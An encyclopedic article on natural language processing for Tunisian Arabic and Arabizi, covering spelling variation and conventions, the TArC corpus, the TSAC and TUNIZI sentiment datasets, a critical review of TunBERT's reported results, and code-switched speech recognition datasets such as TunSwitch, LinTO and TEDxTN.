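# Natural language processing for Tunisian Arabic (Derja) and Arabizi

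## How Tunisian Arabic is spoken and written

Tunisian Arabic is the everyday language of Tunisia and has about 12 million speakers. They call it *Tunsi* (Tunisian) or *Derja* (the common dialect). They learn it at home, and at school they learn Modern Standard Arabic, the formal Arabic of government, education and news. Many of them also speak French and switch between languages within a conversation. Tunisian Arabic has no official spelling. People write it in Arabic letters, in Latin letters, or in a mix of both.

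Natural language processing is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translation, speech recognition, search and chatbots. Nearly all of it now relies on learning from examples, so it works best for languages with plenty of text and consistent spelling, and Tunisian Arabic has neither.

### The spoken language

Someone who knows only Modern Standard Arabic would recognise many Tunisian words but still misread the sentence. The verb *khdem*, for example, means "to serve" in the standard language and "to work" in Tunisia. *Normalized Orthography for Tunisian Arabic* (Turki, Ellouze and colleagues, 2024) lists many such shifts, along with differences in grammar. Tunisian verbs use the same second-person form for men and women. The future takes a separate word, *besh*, before the verb, and negation puts *ma* before the verb and *-sh* after it. Tunisians also fuse short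 words together, so "what should I do" becomes the single word *shnaʿmel*.

*A Conventional Orthography for Tunisian Arabic* (Zribi, Boujelbane and colleagues, 2014) describes the dialect and Standard Arabic as a continuum on which mixed forms dominate.

Tunisian Arabic has borrowed words from several languages. Berber, which was spoken in Tunisia before Arabic, accounts for 8 to 9% of the vocabulary by one estimate, including *kusksi* (couscous). Ottoman rule brought Turkish words and the Turkish ending *-ji*, which turns a noun into an occupation, as in *qahwaji* (a person who serves coffee), from *qahwa* (coffee). Italian settlers and traders brought words such as *kujina* (kitchen, from *cucina*). French came with the protectorate that ended in 1956 and supplied many words, such as *bortman* (a flat, from *appartement*).

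Pronunciation varies by region, and the variation in the letter ق matters a good deal for spelling. People in Tunis usually pronounce it as *q*, a *k* made at the very back of the mouth, while people in the north-west, south-west and south-east say *g*. In a few words everyone says *g*, and the choice between the two sounds can change the meaning. For example, *garn* means "horn" and *qarn* means "century".

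### From Arabic letters to Arabizi

An invented sentence, "My friend will give your brother a lot of money tomorrow", shows how far the written forms can drift apart.

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | سيعطي صديقي أخاك مالًا كثيرًا غدًا |
| Tunisian Arabic, Arabic letters | صاحبي باش يعطي خوك برشا فلوس غدوة |
| Tunisian Arabic, Arabizi | sa7bi bech ya3ti 5ouk barcha flous ghodwa |
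| The same, other spellings | sahbi bech yaati khouk barsha flous ghodwa |
| The same, other spellings | sa7by besh ya3ty khouk brcha flous 8odwa |

The Standard Arabic sentence starts with the verb and marks the future with a prefix, while the Tunisian sentence starts with the word for "friend" and marks the future with *besh*. The word for "a lot" also changes from *kathiran* in Standard Arabic to *barsha* in Tunisian.

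The last three rows are Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. People began using it on early phones and computers that handled Arabic script badly or not at all, and continued after devices supported the script properly. Gugliotta (2024) points out in *Tunisian Arabizi* that introductory texts until recently still described the dialect as mainly oral, although Tunisians had by then been writing it on social media every day for some twenty years.

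Nobody ever laid down rules for Arabizi, so the only way to learn how it works is to look at what people type. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, did this on the largest scale so far, in an online survey of 189 Arabic speakers that ran from June to August 2025. Most came from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. Besides asking for opinions, the researchers showed people common words of their own dialect in Arabic letters and asked how they would write them in Arabizi. The answers became a word list, VARabiziLex, with 210 words, 40 of them Tunisian. The digits stand for consonants that have no obvious Latin letter:

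| Digit | Arabic letter | Sound | What Tunisians typed for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ع | a tightening deep in the throat | 3 (133 times), a vowel (19) |
| 7 | ح | a strong, breathy *h* | 7 (129), h (57) |
| 5 | خ | *ch* in Scottish *loch* | 5 (29), kh (28) |
| 9 | ق | *k* at the back of the mouth | 9 (19), g (8), k (2) |
| 8 | غ | close to a French *r* | gh (21), 8 (9) |

Some digits resemble the Arabic letters they represent. The digit 3 looks like a mirrored ع, and 9 has the loop of ق. The digit 5 represents the first sound of *khamsa*, the Arabic word for five. French influences how Tunisians spell other sounds. They wrote the *sh* sound as *ch* 51 times and as *sh* only 9 times, whereas Egyptians, whose second language is more often English, never used *ch*.

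### How much the spelling varies

Each Tunisian word drew 28.8 answers on average but only 6.2 different spellings, so the variation is far from random. For قديم ("old"), 18 of 29 people wrote *9dim*, 7 wrote *gdim*, 2 wrote *kdim*, and one each wrote *9adim* and *gdime*. Although 62% chose the most common form, the chance that two of these people picked at random spelled the word identically is only 43%. A program that compares words letter by letter would treat the five forms as five unrelated words.

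Some of this is probably a difference in accent rather than spelling, since people from regions that say *g* have good reason to write *gdim*. The survey cannot settle this, because everything in the table about ق comes from "old", the only word on the Tunisian list with that letter.

The spelling of other words varied much less or much more. All 29 people wrote *bou* for "father". For "laugh" (ضحك), the list has 20 forms, including a few that the researchers judged mistaken, and only six people wrote the most common one, *dha7k*. These choices multiply over a sentence, so the invented example above has 2⁵ = 32 versions even if we count only the two most common spellings of "my friend", "give", "your brother", "a lot" and "tomorrow".

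Six spellings per word is more likely too low than too high, because people filling in a form one word at a time have no reason to hurry or to stretch a word for emphasis. Keleg and colleagues cite an earlier count of 69 spellings of "God willing" in one collection of Algerian comments.

### Who still uses Arabizi

Some Tunisian respondents considered Arabizi useful only in limited contexts, while others preferred it to Arabic script, and four said they type Arabic only in Arabizi. Nine had never used it. Tunisians and Moroccans also seemed more likely than other respondents to reply in Arabizi, even to a message in Arabic script.

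Arabizi use may be declining. In all five countries, more respondents said their use of Arabizi had fallen since they started texting than said it had risen. The drop was steepest in Egypt, where ten respondents had given it up, followed by Tunisia and Morocco. Respondents were comparing themselves with their younger selves, so part of the drop may only reflect that adults text differently from teenagers. Forum posts are better evidence. In a 2022 study cited by Keleg and colleagues, Karen McNeil found that the share of Arabizi comments on the forum Tunisia-Sat.com had fallen, while Tunisian Arabic had gained ground on Modern Standard Arabic. This suggests that more Tunisians are writing dialect in Arabic letters, rather than writing less of it.

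These proportions don't describe Tunisians in general, and the researchers don't claim that their sample is representative. They used snowball sampling, posting the link on social media, passing it to people they knew and sending it to mailing lists for language technology researchers. They expect researchers, students and AI enthusiasts to be overrepresented, and most respondents were between about 24 and 44 years old.

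### Why French favours Latin letters

Code-switching means changing language within a conversation or a sentence. Here is a Tunisian example from the web: *ena ba3d ma grossesse houayji el kdom el kollehom waleou motivation*. The writer means that since her pregnancy her old clothes have all become a motivation to her. *Ma grossesse* and *motivation* are French, and the other eight words are Tunisian. (*Kdom* is the plural of "old", here with a *k*.)

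A writer using Latin letters can leave the French as it is, but one using Arabic letters has to either switch keyboards and writing direction mid-sentence or respell the French by ear. Respelling creates new ambiguities. *TArC* (Gugliotta and Dinarelli, 2022), whose corpus contains this sentence, notes that French *ma* ("my") would become ما, which is already a Tunisian particle and also a way of writing "water". In comments on the 2025 survey, 11 respondents from various countries said it was convenient not to change keyboards. A few said that loanwords blend better in Arabizi, or that Arabic keyboards lack letters their dialect needs.

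French words in Arabizi do not always keep their French spelling. Nearly all Tunisians in the survey spelled *villa* as in French, but only 12 of 31 answers used the French spelling of *placard* (cupboard), and the others included *blakar*, *plakar* and *placar*. Checking words against a French dictionary would therefore identify only some of them. Tunisians mix languages at least as freely in speech, which is a separate problem for speech recognition.

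### Rules for spelling, and a corpus without them

One response to free spelling is to write rules. In 2014, Zribi and colleagues adapted CODA (Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic), an existing set of conventions for Egyptian Arabic, to Tunisian. They aimed to make text consistent for computers by staying close to the spelling rules of Modern Standard Arabic. *COTA 2.0* (Mekki, Zribi and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. "They came out" is spelled خرجوا, with a silent last letter that many people leave off. "There is" has the single spelling ثمة, for which the researchers found ten alternatives in their data, including فما and ثاما. All ten were in Arabic letters, so switching from Arabizi to Arabic script does not by itself make spelling consistent.

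Staying close to Standard Arabic hides some differences in pronunciation. The standard has no letters for *p*, *v* and *g*, so the 2014 rules use the letters for *b*, *f* and *q* instead. The words for "horn" and "century" from the earlier example are therefore spelled the same.

Computers do seem able to apply the rules. Mekki and colleagues built a program that uses patterns and word lists to rewrite social media text according to them. When several corrections are possible, it picks the one that most often occurs in sequence with the neighbouring words. In their test it removed 95.72% of the spelling errors, but it handles only text in Arabic letters, not Arabizi.

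A later version of the spelling conventions, CODA* (pronounced "CODA Star"), covers all Arabic dialects and departs slightly from the 2014 Tunisian rules. For example, "a lot" is برشة in the 2014 rules and برشا in the newer ones. Turki and colleagues report that computational linguists have largely settled on it but ordinary writers have not taken it up. They also object that it suits people who know Modern Standard Arabic, which many Tunisians abroad do not. Their own revision adds letters for *p*, *v* and *g*. In their 2017 dictation tests, however, participants found spelling modelled on Modern Standard Arabic less confusing than spelling by sound. Whichever convention researchers adopt, text from real users will follow none of them.

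The other response is to collect text as people wrote it and add the missing information by hand. Gugliotta and Dinarelli did this in TArC, the Tunisian Arabish Corpus ("Arabish" is another name for Arabizi). It has 43,327 words: 16,056 from social networks, 11,909 from forums, 8,691 from rap lyrics and 6,671 from blogs. For each word the corpus gives a label (Arabizi, foreign or emoticon), a transliteration into Arabic letters, a division into meaningful parts, a part of speech and a dictionary form. The transliteration follows CODA Star and, according to the project's first description, *TArC* (2020), also takes the 2014 Tunisian rules into account. French words stay in French. In the first block of about 6,000 words, roughly one in six was foreign.

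To save labour, the researchers split the text into seven blocks. A model annotated each block and a human annotator corrected it. The researchers then trained a new model on all the corrected blocks and used it to annotate the next one. The annotator was not a native speaker but had lived in Tunisia for some years and consulted native speakers throughout.

The final model converted Arabizi words to the correct Arabic spelling 83% of the time. It split words into their parts correctly about 82% of the time when given Arabizi, and about 97% when given the normalised Arabic spelling. This gap is the clearest evidence that free spelling makes the language harder to process. Most of the difficulty lay in working out which word the writer meant, with comparatively little in analysing it.

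### Training and scoring with little data

TArC took three years to build and is about as long as a short novel. This is typical of a low-resource language, one with little text, speech or labelled data for training models. Developers usually work around the shortage by training a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a language from large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by predicting hidden or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples of one task. For Tunisian Arabic, that task is often sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. TUNIZI, a 2020 dataset of Arabizi comments, serves this purpose.

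The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It can mislead when one class is much larger than another. Suppose 90 of 100 comments are positive and a program labels every comment positive. Its accuracy is 90%, even though it cannot tell positive comments from the rest.

The F1 score is stricter. For a given class, precision $P$ is the share of the program's labels for that class that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the true members of the class that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

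$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the example, the positive class has $P = 0.90$ and $R = 1$, so its F1 is 0.95. The program finds no negative comments, so the F1 for that class is 0. Macro F1, the unweighted average over the classes, is 0.47.

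## The TUNIZI dataset and the TunBERT model

In 2020 the Tunisian start-up iCompass released TUNIZI, a set of labelled Arabizi comments. A year later, iCompass and the AI company InstaDeep released TunBERT, a language model for Tunisian Arabic. The two are not a close match, because TunBERT was trained only on text in Arabic letters and TUNIZI is entirely in Latin letters.

### What is in TUNIZI

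Fourati, Messaoudi and Haddad (2020) built the TUNIZI dataset from comments on YouTube videos about sport, politics, comedy, television and music. They used a script to remove comments in French and English, then removed the ones it had missed by hand. They also deleted links, emoji and punctuation. The resulting dataset has 9,210 comments, averaging just under nine words each. Of these, 4,838 are negative and 4,372 are positive, with no neutral class. A typical negative comment is *nakrhek 5atrek kadheb*, "I hate you because you are a liar".

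Five native speakers labelled the comments: two men in their forties with doctorates, two 25-year-old engineers at iCompass and a 23-year-old student. They divided the comments equally, so only one person labelled each comment, and the two women in the group then checked the labels. The usual practice is to have at least two people label the same comments independently and to report how often they agree. Fourati and colleagues give no such figure, so it is hard to know how many labels are doubtful.

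In *Learning Word Representations for Tunisian Sentiment Analysis*, Messaoudi, Haddad and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of classifier on TUNIZI and on a similar number of Arabizi comments from Facebook. It classified 78.3% of the TUNIZI comments correctly and 93.2% of the Facebook comments. TUNIZI's YouTube comments may be harder to classify, or their labels may be less consistent, but there is no good way to tell without a score for agreement between annotators.

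The reported size of the dataset also varies. Messaoudi and colleagues count 9,911 comments in TUNIZI, most of them positive, although their text repeats the original split of 47% positive and 53% negative. The copy described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for TUNIZI* has only 3,000. Scores reported on TUNIZI may therefore come from different sets of comments.

### What the language filter leaves out

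Messaoudi and colleagues cite a study of 1.2 million Tunisian social media comments, in which 53% used Latin letters, 34% Arabic letters and 13% both. Of the comments in Latin letters, 87% were Arabizi and the rest were French or English. If YouTube comments are similar, the filter removed roughly one Latin-letter comment in eight. A company that wanted to know what Tunisians think of its product would need another classifier for the French and English comments, and a way to send each comment to the right classifier.

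The line between French and Tunisian comments is hard to draw because the filter worked on whole comments and kept mixed ones. One comment in the data begins *je suis d'accord avec vous* ("I agree with you") and continues in Tunisian. According to Messaoudi and colleagues, most TUNIZI comments contain French words or words derived from French. Neither team gives a rule for how much French makes a comment French.

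One of their experiments shows how much French remains. They compared two sets of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words it tends to appear near. A classifier using vectors learned from TUNIZI itself got 67.2% right, while one using vectors learned from 1.6 billion words of French web text got 70.2%. The French vectors did slightly better because TUNIZI has only about 80,000 words, too few to learn much from.

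The 78.3% came from mBERT, a model that Google pretrained on 104 languages. mBERT splits any word missing from its vocabulary into smaller pieces, down to single letters if necessary. Two spellings of a Tunisian word can therefore share some pieces, which probably helps with Arabizi.

### TSAC had Arabizi labels three years earlier

The Tunisian Sentiment Analysis Corpus (TSAC), released in 2017, already included labelled Arabizi comments when Fourati and colleagues presented TUNIZI as the first labelled dataset of Tunisian Arabizi. They cited a 2018 survey which had wrongly concluded that all existing Tunisian datasets used Arabic letters. Mdhaffar, Bougares and colleagues describe TSAC in *Sentiment Analysis of Tunisian Dialect* (2017). It contains about 17,000 comments, labelled positive or negative, taken from the Facebook pages of Tunisian radio and television stations between January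 2015 and June 2016. Some are in Arabic letters, some in Latin letters and a few in both, and they explicitly call the Latin-letter writing Arabizi.

iCompass later counted the Latin-letter comments in TSAC and found 9,196, only 14 fewer than TUNIZI has. These are the Facebook comments on which the classifier scored 93.2%. A narrower claim is more defensible: TUNIZI may be the first such dataset with nothing but Arabizi in it. Even so, anyone could have made one by filtering TSAC, as iCompass itself did within months.

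When they released TSAC, Mdhaffar and colleagues also tested whether Tunisian needs its own labelled data. They trained classifiers on film reviews in Modern Standard Arabic, on book reviews in a mix of Standard Arabic and dialects, and on TSAC, then tested them on 3,400 other TSAC comments, half positive and half negative. The best classifier, a small neural network, was wrong 22% of the time after training on TSAC. It was wrong 48% of the time after training on the film reviews and 49% after training on the book reviews, hardly better than guessing. Adding the reviews to the Tunisian comments did not help.

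Part of that gap comes from the script, since the reviews were all in Arabic letters and more than half of TSAC is not. The classifier trained on Tunisian also made mistakes, such as labelling *Alah la trabahkom la daniya w la a5ra* as positive. The comment is a curse asking God to deny someone success in this world and the next, but apart from the negation it looks much like a blessing.

### The 100,000-comment successor

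iCompass soon decided that TUNIZI was too small. Fourati, Haddad and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing A large Tunisian Arabizi Dialectal Dataset for Sentiment Analysis*, describe a successor with 100,000 comments from various social networks, a third label for neutral comments, and ten annotators. The annotators again divided the work equally. This time they had guidelines for ambiguous cases, but the paper still has no agreement score.

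| Dataset | Source | Negative | Positive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAC, Latin-letter part (2017) | Facebook | 3,856 | 5,340 | none |
| TUNIZI (2020) | YouTube | 4,838 | 4,372 | none |
| Successor (2021) | several networks | 43,767 | 52,711 | 3,522 |

On positive and negative comments alone, mBERT reached 82.9% accuracy and the same macro F1. When the researchers included neutral comments, their best system still had 80.3% accuracy, but its macro F1 was only 58.0%. If the F1 for positive and negative comments was about 82%, the F1 for neutral ones would be about 10%. The neutral label is close to useless for training at this size. Only 3.5% of the comments on sport, politics and television were labelled neutral, which is also a little suspicious.

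The comments were also used in a public competition on Zindi, a platform for data science contests. Zindi's *AI4D iCompass Social Media Sentiment Analysis for Tunisian Arabizi* (2020) ran from November 2020 to March 2021, offered $2,000 in prizes and drew 309 active participants. The announcement called the data "the only known Tunisian Arabizi dataset in existence", although iCompass had published its own results on the Arabizi in TSAC a month earlier.

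Zindi ranked entries by accuracy, so if the test comments had the same mix of labels, a team that never predicted "neutral" would have lost at most 3.5 percentage points. The test labels may also have been public throughout the contest, which was possibly a bigger problem. Zindi describes the data as 100,000 comments, and iCompass' *Tunizi* (2020), the open record of a dataset with the same description, is dated one week before the contest began. However, the rules banned outside data, and Zindi planned to review the code of the top 20 teams.

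### How TunBERT learned from 67 megabytes

TunBERT is a version of BERT, a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT reads a text and produces a numerical representation of each word in its context, rather than writing text as a chatbot does.

Messaoudi, Haddad and colleagues (2021), in *TunBERT*, pretrained the model on two exercises:

- **Masked words.** The program hides 15% of the words in a text, and the model has to guess them from the rest. In the Tunisian sentence from the previous section, "My friend will give your brother a lot of money tomorrow", it might have to recover *barsha* ("a lot") from the words around it.
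- **Next sentence.** The model sees two sentences and has to decide whether the second one followed the first in the original document. Half the time it did, and half the time it is a random sentence from elsewhere in the collection.

The second exercise suits books and articles better than social media. InstaDeep's code page describes the training text as 500,000 social media comments. If each "sentence" was a separate comment, the next one would often have come from another person, and there may have been little to learn from the order.

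TunBERT's training text came from social media, blogs and websites and was only 67.2 MB. AraBERT was trained on 24 GB, more than 350 times as much, mostly news in Modern Standard Arabic. Messaoudi and colleagues also kept only text in Arabic script, so TunBERT was not trained on Arabizi, which is used in about half of Tunisian comments. They list a model for both scripts as a next step.

Some evidence suggests that such a model would have been worthwhile. Fourati and colleagues (2021) cite a BERT model that other researchers had pretrained on 7.7 million Arabizi tweets, collected with Egyptian keywords. It reached an F1 of 83.8% on TUNIZI, compared with 78.1% for iCompass's best mBERT system. The two teams may have split the data differently, but pretraining on Arabizi from another country seems to have helped.

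Some of the published training figures add up and others do not. TunBERT trained for 1.28 million steps with 128 examples per step, and went through the whole collection 330 times:

$$\frac{1{,}280{,}000 \times 128}{330} \approx 496{,}000$$

That file size fits the stated 500,000 sentences but not the stated 48.2 million words. That many words would leave only 1.4 bytes per word, when a single Arabic letter normally takes two, and would mean 96 words per sentence, which is very long for a social media comment. A misplaced decimal point could explain the mismatch, since 4.8 million words would give about 14 bytes per word and just under 10 words per sentence. Either way, TunBERT was probably trained on far fewer words than its developers reported.

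### Sentiment: a narrow lead and an older winner

Messaoudi and colleagues conclude that TunBERT sets a new state of the art "on all the tasks on all datasets". They compared it with mBERT, AraBERT and GigaBERT, a model for English and Arabic, fine-tuning all four with the same settings. These are the macro F1 scores, in percent, for the tests that involved sorting texts into two classes:

| Test | mBERT | AraBERT | GigaBERT | TunBERT |
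|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAC, Arabic-letter comments | 91.03 | 94.91 | 93.39 | 96.98 |
| Election tweets | 36.89 | 72.57 | 65.32 | 76.45 |
| Tunisian or another dialect | 68.93 | 76.70 | 65.30 | 87.14 |
| Tunisian or Algerian | 86.40 | 87.37 | 0 | 93.25 |

TunBERT's macro F1 on TSAC is 96.98 in the paper's table but 92.98 in its text. The lower figure would put it behind both AraBERT and GigaBERT. The table is more likely to be right, because TunBERT's accuracy was also 96.98%, and macro F1 could be four points lower only if one class made up about an eighth of the test comments. In the whole Arabic-letter part of TSAC, the smaller class makes up 44%. Even with the higher figure, TunBERT's lead is small, since it classified only about 20 more comments correctly than AraBERT, out of 1,516.

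Sayadi, Liwicki and colleagues collected and labelled the election tweets for *Tunisian Dialect and Modern Standard Arabic Dataset for Sentiment Analysis*. The 3,043 tweets are about the 2014 Tunisian elections, some in Tunisian and some in Standard Arabic. TunBERT was the best of the four BERT models on this dataset, but Tw-StAR, an older and much simpler system, had already scored 87.8%, over 11 points higher. Tw-StAR combines representations of short word sequences, ignoring their order. Messaoudi and colleagues acknowledge this result and suggest that the mix of Tunisian and Standard Arabic made the tweets noisy. But Tw-StAR was tested on the same mix, so this doesn't explain much of the difference.

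mBERT scored very low because its fine-tuning had failed. Its accuracy was 58.45% and its macro F1 was 36.89%, exactly the macro F1 of a program that gives every tweet the same label and is right 58.45% of the time. Messaoudi and colleagues also take the low score as a sign that mBERT is unsuitable for noisy text, but a different setting might have fixed the problem. They did not search extensively for good settings because they had limited time and computing power. GigaBERT's score of 0 on Tunisian and Algerian also looks like a failed or missing run, because otherwise the model would have got every sentence wrong.

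### Dialect or just Facebook?

Dialect identification is useful because the same words can mean different things in different countries. In its announcement of TunBERT, InstaDeep (2021) gives the example عندي شقيقة, which other Arabic speakers would understand as "I have a sister" but a Tunisian would understand as "I have a headache".

The data for both dialect tests came partly from shared tasks, public competitions in which teams test systems on the same data. NADI (Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification) supplied 21,000 tweets from 21 Arab countries. Only 747 of the training tweets were Tunisian, so Messaoudi and colleagues added Tunisian comments from TSAC until there were as many Tunisian texts as non-Tunisian ones.

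The non-Tunisian examples were all tweets, while nearly all the Tunisian ones were Facebook comments about radio and television. This was a serious flaw because a model could do well by telling Facebook from Twitter, or talk about television from other topics. It may not fully explain TunBERT's higher score, since the other three models had the same opportunity and scored much lower. But TunBERT was pretrained on social media comments and may have been better at recognising them. Messaoudi and colleagues do not report checking whether any TSAC comments were also in the pretraining text.

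The size of the training set is also hard to explain. With 40,500 examples, an equal split would need about 20,250 Tunisian ones, but the 747 tweets and the 7,452 Arabic-letter comments in TSAC total only about 8,200. Even all of TSAC, including the Arabizi comments, would not be enough. The researchers may have repeated comments or used another source. If they repeated comments before splitting the data, some test examples could also have been in the training set.

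The test on Tunisian and Algerian is more convincing. The sentences in both dialects came from MADAR (Multi-Arabic Dialect Applications and Resources), a project that ran a shared task on closely related dialects in 2019. The test set has only 400 sentences, but TunBERT identified the dialect correctly in about 373 of them and AraBERT in 350. Of all the results, this is the best evidence that pretraining on a small amount of Tunisian text helps.

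### Questions about the constitution

For the last task, Messaoudi and colleagues built the Tunisian Reading Comprehension Dataset from a dialect version of the Tunisian constitution. Four native speakers wrote three questions for each of 432 paragraphs, 1,296 in total. The model has to find the answer to each question in the text.

When the researchers fine-tuned the models on these questions alone, TunBERT gave the exact answer only 2.1% of the time, compared with 26.2% for AraBERT. They then trained all four models on questions in Modern Standard Arabic first, which changed the picture:

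| Model | Exact answers before | Exact answers after | F1 after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 4.25% | 29.07% | 60.86% | 62.18% |
| AraBERT | 26.24% | 24.11% | 63.53% | 70.43% |
| GigaBERT | 0.70% | 29.78% | 62.44% | 66.34% |
| TunBERT | 2.13% | 27.65% | 60.24% | 82.36% |

In Messaoudi and colleagues' table, TunBERT is third in exact answers, last in F1 and first only in recall, although their text says it beat the other models in both exact answers and recall. Recall here is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. A model that copied out the whole paragraph would have perfect recall, so high recall with a low F1 suggests that TunBERT's answers were too long.

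GigaBERT answered 42 questions exactly, mBERT 41, TunBERT 39 and AraBERT 34. These counts are worked out from the paper's percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 141, although the paper gives the size of the test as 135. With so few questions, such small differences are weak evidence of which model is better. Extra training on Standard Arabic made a much larger difference, raising TunBERT's exact answers from 3 to 39. Some of that gain came from practice at answering questions, since the training taught the task as well as the language. The constitution is also a formal text, and Messaoudi and colleagues say that the dataset contains only a small amount of dialect.

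### What came after

In its June 2021 announcement, InstaDeep repeated the claim of state-of-the-art results on all three tasks. It also wrongly stated that Tunisian has no grammatical rules, when the language's verb forms and negation both follow rules. In *TunBERT* (2022), a conference version of the paper, Messaoudi, Cheikhrouhou and colleagues still claimed to match or improve on the state of the art in all three tasks. By 2023 the developers were more cautious, claiming comparable or higher performance.

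Anyone can download two versions of TunBERT, the second trained with Google's own BERT code, as well as the datasets for dialect identification and question answering. InstaDeep's code was last updated in February 2023, according to an index from April 2025.

Other researchers have since produced more labelled data. Fsih's *Corpus TSAC+* provides 72,000 Tunisian comments from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube about radio and television programmes. *TunDC*, by Boulahia and Mars (2026), provides a newer benchmark for sentiment analysis and language modelling.

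## Recognising speech that mixes Tunisian Arabic, French and English

Tunisian speech is difficult to transcribe automatically because speakers switch to French or English mid-sentence, and because Tunisian Arabic has no fixed spelling, so it is often unclear whether a transcript is wrong. A speech recogniser built for mixed speech in 2023 got about three words in ten wrong. The best entry in a 2026 competition got about one in seven wrong, although on a different test.

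### Counting errors

The usual measure is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript by a human and counts the differences:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the system replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the reference. Added words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. The character error rate uses the same formula with letters in place of words.

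Neither measure allows for variant spellings. Suppose a system hears the three-word sentence هذا كتاب باهي, "this is a good book", and writes the first word as هاذا, another spelling of "this". It has recognised every word correctly, but its word error rate is 1/3, or 33%. Writing "pen" instead of "book" would give the same word error rate. The character error rate for the variant spelling is lower, at one extra letter in 11, or 9%.

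### TunSwitch: three recognisers and a mixer

In *Leveraging Data Collection and Unsupervised Learning for Code-Switched Tunisian Arabic Automatic Speech Recognition*, Ben Abdallah, Kabboudi and colleagues (2023) first tested four existing systems on Tunisian speech. On recordings that contained French and English, the best of them, an Arabic version of OpenAI's Whisper large v2, had a word error rate of 85.9%.

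They then collected their own data, TunSwitch. For the Tunisian-only part, 89 people read 2,631 phrases aloud. The mixed part is spontaneous speech from radio shows and podcasts, transcribed by hand, with about 8 hours and 15 minutes for training and 25 minutes for testing. French makes up 13.9% of the words in the mixed training set and English 13.3%. This is about five times as much switching as in the only earlier Tunisian dataset that had any.

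Eight hours is far too little to learn French and English from, so the researchers built the system in stages:

1. They trained a separate recogniser for each language. For every short slice of sound, a recogniser outputs a probability for each letter. The French and English ones learned from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and reached error rates of 10.2% and 18.0% in their own languages.
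2. They froze all three, so that further training could not change them, and fed their outputs into a small network called the mixer. The mixer produces one set of letter probabilities covering all three languages. It is the only part that learned from the mixed recordings.
3. They used a language model to rescore the candidate sentences that these probabilities allow. It was a 4-gram model, which estimates how likely each word is after the three words before it:

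$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_{i-3}, w_{i-2}, w_{i-1})$$

The choice of text for the language model made a large difference on mixed speech:

| Text for the language model | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 40.65% | 13.71% |
| Tunisian only | 47.45% | 17.57% |
| Mixed | 30.41% | 12.77% |
| Mixed, plus 10,000 French and English sentences | 29.47% | 12.44% |

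The Tunisian-only model probably makes recognition worse because it has seen almost no French or English. It gives a correct French word a very low probability, so a candidate that swaps in a similar-sounding Tunisian word can score higher. More Tunisian text would not fix this. The Tunisian collection already had 4.3 million words, while the mixed text that helped so much had only about 24,000.

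The best language model cut the word error rate by 11 points but the character error rate by barely one, so it must mostly have corrected words that were already nearly right.

To get more training data, Ben Abdallah and colleagues also ran their Tunisian recogniser on 153 hours of television and retrained it on its own transcripts. The best error rate on the read phrases fell from 26.64% to 25.54%. On TARIC, a set of conversations about buying train tickets, it stayed at 10.55%, less than half the best earlier result of 22.6%. TARIC is an easy test because people buying train tickets say much the same things.

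### When people judge the transcripts

Ben Abdallah and colleagues read through the errors and noticed that many were only differences in spelling. They asked 25 Tunisians who spoke reasonable French and English to each listen to 50 recordings and say whether the transcripts were correct. Two people judged each recording, and a transcript counted as correct only if both accepted it.

| Share of sentences with an error | Automatic scoring | Human judges |
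|---|---|---|
| Tunisian only | 76.45% | 34.5% |
| Mixed | 96.0% | 66.5% |

The automatic figures look very poor partly because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. With three words in ten wrong, and errors falling at random, a ten-word sentence would be entirely correct only $0.7^{10} \approx 3\%$ of the time.

Spelling probably explains much of the gap between the columns, but the experiment does not show how much. The judges gave a single yes or no per sentence, and the researchers warn that the judges may have missed small mistakes, which would make the system look better than it is. The two judges agreed only 80.4% of the time. Because a disagreement counted as an error, roughly one sentence in five failed on one judge's vote, which has the opposite effect. Even by the judges' count, two in three mixed sentences contained an error. That may be good enough for searching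 an archive of radio programmes, but subtitles would need a lot of correction.

### LinTO: more audio and a spelling dictionary

LinTO, a 2025 dataset by Hedi Naouara and two colleagues, extends TunSwitch to about 93 hours of audio. (*TEDxTN* (Bougares, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 hours and 38 minutes.) Naouara's team added speakers through voice conversion, which changes a recording so that a different voice seems to say the same words. This gives a recogniser more voices to train on, but no new vocabulary or sentences.

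They also compiled a dictionary of about 12,500 words to make spelling consistent. Their recogniser had a word error rate of 20.2% on mixed speech, against 93.8% for Whisper large v3. Bougares and colleagues report 20.51% for the same recogniser on the TunSwitch test set.

LinTO's error rate is a third lower than TunSwitch's 29.47%, but some of that gap may come from making spelling consistent, which can lower the error rate without improving recognition. In the "good book" example, a dictionary that changes هاذا to هذا lowers the error rate from 33% to zero. The extra training data probably helped too, but it isn't possible to tell from these two figures alone how much each contributed.

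The transcripts may also contain errors. Most of those from YouTube began as automatic captions, so any mistakes that survived checking went into the training data as correct answers.

### Talks, phone calls and translation

TEDxTN avoids that problem because professional transcribers fluent in Arabic, French and English wrote its transcripts from scratch, and reviewers then corrected them. The corpus contains 25 hours of speech from 108 TEDx talks given in 11 Tunisian cities, with English translations. More than half of the segments include at least one foreign word.

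The transcribers wrote Tunisian words in Arabic letters and French and English words in Latin letters. Speakers often attach Arabic grammar to a French word, which makes this rule harder to apply. The most common item before a switch is the Arabic article *al* ("the"). For example, the transcribers wrote "the smoking room" as *al* in Arabic letters followed by *fumoir* in Latin letters. If a French word had taken on a Tunisian form, they wrote it in Arabic letters.

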